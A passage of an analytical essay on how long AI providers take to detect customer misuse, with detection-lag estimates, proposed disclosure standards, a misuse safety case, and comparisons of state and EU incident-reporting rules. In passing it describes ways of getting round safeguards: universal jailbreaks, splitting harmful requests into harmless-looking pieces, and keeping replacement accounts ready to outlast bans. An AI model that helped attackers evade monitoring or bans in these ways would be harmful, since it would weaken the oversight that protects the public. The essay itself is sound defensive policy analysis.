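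The estimate wouldn't apply to methods the testers hadn't thought of. It would also leave out most outside tips, because a planted fraud has no real victims to complain. To average the results across kinds of misuse, the provider would need to know how common each kind is, including among the cases it never catches.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a detection lag measured with planted accounts, and no independent study seems to have measured one on a live service. Outside researchers who tried this without permission would be breaking the provider's rules and could lose their accounts.

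The closest equivalents are laboratory tests. The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, for example, contains about 6,200 simulated conversations and marks where the harm begins in the harmful ones. In one conversation, an AI agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68. Pramod and colleagues count message 25 as the first harmful commitment, but someone else might reasonably choose message 14. Dating an onset can therefore require judgement even with the whole record. The benchmark also locates the onset by message number rather than time, and 68 messages could take minutes or weeks.

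A provider could measure how much real misuse it had missed by searching old records more than once. It could set aside one month's conversations, search them with its current tools, and search them again six months later with better tools and new clues. If the first search found 40 schemes and the second found 15 more, the first had missed at least 27% of the schemes in those conversations. The provider could also estimate when the 15 new schemes began and include their detection lags with those of the first 40.

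Anthropic has described single searches of this kind, including its 30-day sweep for research linked to adversarial state institutions and its review of conversations from contractors' unfiltered platforms. It hasn't published a comparison of two searches of the same records. To run the second search, a provider would have to keep at least a sample of conversations well beyond the usual 30 days. That would raise the privacy objections to longer storage again, though for far fewer customers.

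### What a provider could publish without exposing users

Much of the missing information is dates and counts that providers probably already have. Epidemiologists publish similar data about patients. Charniga and colleagues suggest protecting identities by giving dates relative to an undisclosed day or by widening the range around each date. They also warn that the data should stay linked to the course of the epidemic, because the correction for growth depends on that link. For AI misuse, reporting only the quarter in which a scheme began would probably allow this correction without identifying anyone.

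A minimum standard could cover the following items.

| Item | Form of publication | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| All discovered cases above a stated level of seriousness | Number per half-year, by broad type | Shows how selective the case studies are |
| Onset | Earliest and latest possible quarter | Allows corrections for uncertain dates, truncation and growth |
| Detection lag | Bands such as under a day, 1–7, 8–30, 31–90, 91–180 and over 180 days, with "at least" where older records are gone | Gives the distribution, not just an average |
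| Response time | The same bands | Keeps slow discovery separate from slow action |
| Source | Own work, outside tip, or both independently | Gives the overlap for capture–recapture |
| Actor | One entry per person or group, with the number of linked accounts | Stops repeated bans from lowering the average |
| Storage period | Days, by product | Shows the longest lag that the records could reveal |
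| Planted accounts | Number run and number discovered, by lag band | Provides cases with a known onset |

Some combinations would still be rare enough to identify someone, such as a single biological case in one quarter, but the provider could merge any group with fewer than, say, ten cases into a larger one. A more serious objection is that misusers could learn which kinds of misuse take longest to discover. Broad categories and a six-month delay would limit this, and the published case studies already contain far more specific information about what has worked.

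The provider should group cases by when they began, not when it discovered them, and update the figures as it finds more. Suppose it reports 80 known schemes that began in one quarter, of which it discovered 60, or 75%, within 30 days of their start. A year later it has found another 40 from the same quarter, all with longer lags, and the share falls to 50%. Publishing both figures would show readers how much the first overstated the provider's speed.

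Anthropic could begin with the 832 accounts. It has already summarised the activity on each one. It keeps flagged exchanges for up to two years, so it could probably still date the start of the misuse for many of the accounts. After merging accounts that belonged to the same hacker, it could publish the number of hackers in each lag band without naming anyone.

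## How far can safety claims and reporting laws rely on timely detection?

If misuse usually takes longer than a month to discover, a month without any detections says little about whether a new model is safe. Suppose detection lags are exponentially distributed with a mean of 60 days. A campaign that began at a random time in the last 30 days has had only 15 days on average to come to light. The chance that the provider has found it is

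1 − (60/30) × (1 − e^(−30/60)) ≈ 21%.

Suppose the provider estimated a 50% chance before the release that one such campaign would start in the first month. Finding nothing should lower that estimate only to 44%.

If several people might start campaigns, a month without detections sets only a loose upper limit on how many did. The table's last column gives the largest expected number of campaigns that would still leave a 5% chance of detecting none.

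| Mean lag | Chance of having found a campaign that began in the first month | Expected campaigns compatible with finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 77% | 4 |
| 14 days | 59% | 5 |
| 60 days | 21% | 14 |
| 180 days | 8% | 38 |

A provider's count of the misuse that began in a given month becomes more complete over time. If the mean detection lag is 60 days and the provider eventually detects every campaign, it will have found 71% of the first month's campaigns by the end of the third month and 94% by the end of the sixth. A safety claim based on a lack of detections therefore needs an estimate of the lag and of the share of misuse that the provider never finds.

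### A safety case based on effort

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) outlines two such arguments for misuse. One is that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, and the other is that safeguards prevent people from using its dangerous capabilities.

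In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked out an example of the second kind with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. Their hypothetical developer estimates how much extra time attackers would need because of the safeguards, and whether that would make enough of them give up. It doesn't count detected misuse.

1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Paid testers try to get useful answers to them from a model with safeguards, and the developer records how many requests each tester gets through in a given time.
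2. The developer adds time for bans. It doesn't actually ban the testers, but tells them when it would have done so and adds a penalty to their time. A separate group sets the size of the penalty by trying to get round the identity checks on new accounts.
3. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they are willing to spend, how likely they are to succeed with an unprotected model, and how much damage a success would do.
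4. The developer combines these estimates into an expected yearly damage.

The formula for the last step is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) is the distribution of the time people are willing to spend. Safeguards delay success by the time an attacker spends getting past them. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the model and checks that the rest is below a set limit.

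An invented example shows how bans can delay an attacker. Suppose a project takes 100 requests. With an unprotected model, an attacker makes two useful requests a day and finishes in 50 days. Safeguards add half a day to each request, which raises the total to 100 days. The provider also bans the attacker after every ten requests, and each new account takes five days to obtain. The attacker needs nine new accounts, which adds 45 days and brings the total to 145.

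If 20 people try each year, and the time they are willing to spend is again exponentially distributed with a mean of 50 days, 37% would last for 50 days but only 5.5% for 145. The expected number of successes falls from 0.74 a year to 0.11.

In this kind of safety case, the detection lag for individual attackers matters only because it affects when their accounts are banned, and the developer doesn't measure how long real bans take. In the example, if bans came three weeks later than in the test, each account would last 31 requests. The attacker would need three new accounts instead of nine and would finish in 115 days. There would be 0.20 successes a year, nearly twice the safety case's estimate. If the attacker had replacement accounts ready, as the Alibaba-linked distillers did, bans wouldn't delay the attacker and there would be 0.27 successes a year.

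### How long does the developer have to react?

Safeguards can also fail after release, for example if someone finds a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past them for any request. Clymer and colleagues' developer therefore keeps testing, and its testers search the internet and black markets for new methods. If the developer expects the risk to exceed the limit, it has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access, a deadline Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary.

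One simulation tested whether a month would be fast enough by introducing a universal jailbreak while attackers were already at work. With its example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the limit because the attackers still needed time to finish their projects.

If the month starts when the developer identifies the problem, the developer has about two months to notice the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues mostly define the month this way, but in one place they count the time to notice as part of it. If noticing took 60 days on average and followed the same exponential distribution, the developer would notice within two months only 63% of the time.

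The three months also depend on who the attackers are. Clymer and colleagues consider novices with less than $30,000 who need at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm. The result wouldn't apply to an expert who needs only one answer, or to the ShinyHunters affiliates, who took over a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats an open question and call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

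The calculation also assumes that attackers send the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected model, and only spend longer getting them answered. In practice, many misusers split their work into harmless-looking pieces. If splitting is quicker than getting each openly harmful request past the safeguards, the calculation overstates the protection. Testers may also rephrase and split requests, so the developer can account for some of this effect if the testers are at least as skilled as the attackers.

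Computer Weekly reported that the UK AI Security Institute's testers found universal jailbreaks within minutes in earlier models, but needed several hours for later ones. This is an improvement, but several hours would add almost nothing to a 50-day project if the jailbreak kept working. The developer in the example updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly found jailbreaks, so an attacker may have to start again many times. That works only if the developer finds the jailbreaks quickly, so a safety case based on the effort attackers need still depends on detection.

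### What the reporting laws cover

California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules for reporting serious incidents involving the most advanced AI models. California's rules are in SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), and New York's are in the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026). The EU's are in the AI Act, and part of the EU code of practice explains how a provider can comply with them (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*).

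| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January | In force from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary way to meet duties that began in August 2025 |
| Misuse that counts | Catastrophic harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | The same | Serious incidents, including a single death or a serious cybersecurity breach |
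| Deadline for first report | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Start of the deadline | Discovery of the incident | Determination that it occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Awareness that the model was involved |
| Information for lawmakers or the public | Yearly anonymised report to lawmakers from 2027 | The same, from 2028 | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive details removed |

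New York is preparing to enforce its law. Its registration portal for developers opened on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In the EU, the Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

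The two state laws cover very little misuse. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) match California's. To be covered, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. When a customer misuses a model, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or have carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

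The attack at Tumbler Ridge, which killed eight people and wounded 27, wouldn't meet the states' definition of a reportable incident. The espionage by the group GTG-1002 might not meet it either, because human operators spent a few minutes approving the work. The biological projects on Claude wouldn't count because nobody has been harmed. Both states set a 24-hour deadline for reporting an imminent danger to life to the police or another authority, but it too applies only to incidents that meet the definition, so a user's threat to attack a school wouldn't trigger it.

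New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition. The text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, included "unauthorized use of a frontier model" and critical failures of safeguards if they gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This definition could have covered some dangerous projects before they hurt anyone, but the state replaced it in March 2026 with one closer to California's.

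The EU code covers much more. Providers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death the model led to, even indirectly, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The ShinyHunters break-in at a French retail chain could count as a reportable incident. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explained incident reporting for high-risk AI systems but didn't cover the separate duty for general-purpose models.

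### No limit on the time before discovery

None of the three sets of rules limits how long misuse can go undiscovered. A provider that discovered a reportable incident three days after it happened and told California 17 days later would miss the deadline by two days. Another provider that discovered a similar incident after 200 days and reported it the next day would meet the deadline, even though California would learn of that incident 201 days after it happened, compared with 20 days for the first.

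New York's deadline is harder to avoid than California's because it can start before the provider reaches a formal conclusion. The provider has 72 hours once it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This should stop it from delaying a report by keeping an investigation open. But if the facts are in a flagged conversation that no one has read, a court might decide that the provider hasn't yet learned them, and a long review queue would then postpone the deadline.

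The EU deadline can also start late because a provider may read about an attack in the news and learn only months later that the attacker used its model. The code partly addresses this by directing providers to check police reports, news and social media for incidents, and to monitor their models after release, for example by analysing records in ways that protect privacy. A provider that made no effort to look would therefore be breaking the code, but the code sets no time limit for finding incidents.

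The reports will also reveal little about detection lags. California and New York ask for the date of the incident, but not when the misuser first used the model or when the provider discovered the misuse. Under the EU code, reports should include start and end dates and the chain of events, which might let regulators calculate some lags. Outsiders probably won't be able to calculate them, because California and New York exempt the reports from public records requests. The versions that California's lawmakers see may also omit companies' trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025).

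Safety frameworks could fill part of this gap. Both states require large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. If a company promised in its framework to review certain alerts within 24 hours, that promise would become legally binding. In New York, breaking it could cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The public could hold the company to the deadline, but the company would have a good reason to leave it out. Anthropic's goal of automating misuse investigations by January 2027, for example, doesn't limit how long misuse may go unnoticed.

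New York could require more disclosure without passing another law. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the new state office may require companies to report or publish additional information, including after a critical safety incident. That might allow the office to demand detection times, although companies could dispute whether the power covers less serious misuse. In Congress, a draft House bill would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks, but would also bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

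### Should providers have to publish detection times?

The best argument for a legal requirement is that companies have little reason to publish these figures voluntarily. A provider that reported an average lag of 60 days would look worse than a competitor that published nothing, even if the competitor's lag was 200 days. If every provider had to publish, customers and regulators could compare them, and slow providers would be under pressure to improve. Outsiders could also check whether a safety claim was based on a realistic lag.

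One objection is that the figures would help attackers. If a provider published a mean lag of 60 days for fraud and the lags were exponentially distributed, a fraudster could work out that a ten-day scheme had about an 85% chance of going unnoticed. Attackers might also move to whichever provider was slowest. Publishing the figures later and in broad categories, as suggested earlier, would reduce this risk, and regulators could keep figures for biological misuse confidential. Criminals can already learn a lot from their own banned accounts, so for common kinds of misuse the figures would probably help them little.

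A second objection is that publication would reward easy catches. A provider with ten serious cases and an average lag of 120 days could add 90 trivial cases that it caught within a day, and its average would fall to about 13 days even though it caught the serious ones no sooner. It could also lower its average by no longer searching old records, since those searches find the misuse that went unnoticed longest. Zero data retention would have a similar effect, because a provider without old records could never discover that a customer had misused its model for months.

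Separate figures for serious cases would prevent the first trick but not the others. Planted test accounts would be more reliable, because the provider couldn't choose which cases to count. A regulator could appoint independent testers to run them and require the provider to allow the tests. The testers would need to keep their methods secret.

The third objection, that it would **encourage intrusive monitoring**, is harder to answer. A provider under pressure to report shorter lags might store conversations for longer, let staff read more of them and ban people on weaker evidence. Since faster detection tends to bring more false alarms, providers should have to publish their wrongful bans alongside their detection times. The testers could also plant innocent accounts that look suspicious, such as a novelist researching poisons or a scientist working on a vaccine, to check whether a provider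 that catches misuse quickly also bans many innocent users.

These objections apply much more strongly to a legal maximum. If the law required providers to discover serious misuse within 30 days, a company that searched its old records and found a nine-month campaign would prove that it had broken the law, while a company that never searched would appear to have complied. A duty to publish would also discourage such searches, but less strongly, because a long lag would embarrass the company without making it liable.

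A more modest rule would apply only to safety claims that cite a lack of detected misuse as evidence. The provider would have to state the detection lag it had assumed and show how the result would change if the true lag were twice as long. In the example at the start of this section, doubling the mean lag to 120 days would reduce the chance of having found a campaign from 21% to about 12%. The provider wouldn't have to reveal any cases, store more conversations or tell attackers how quickly it had caught anyone.
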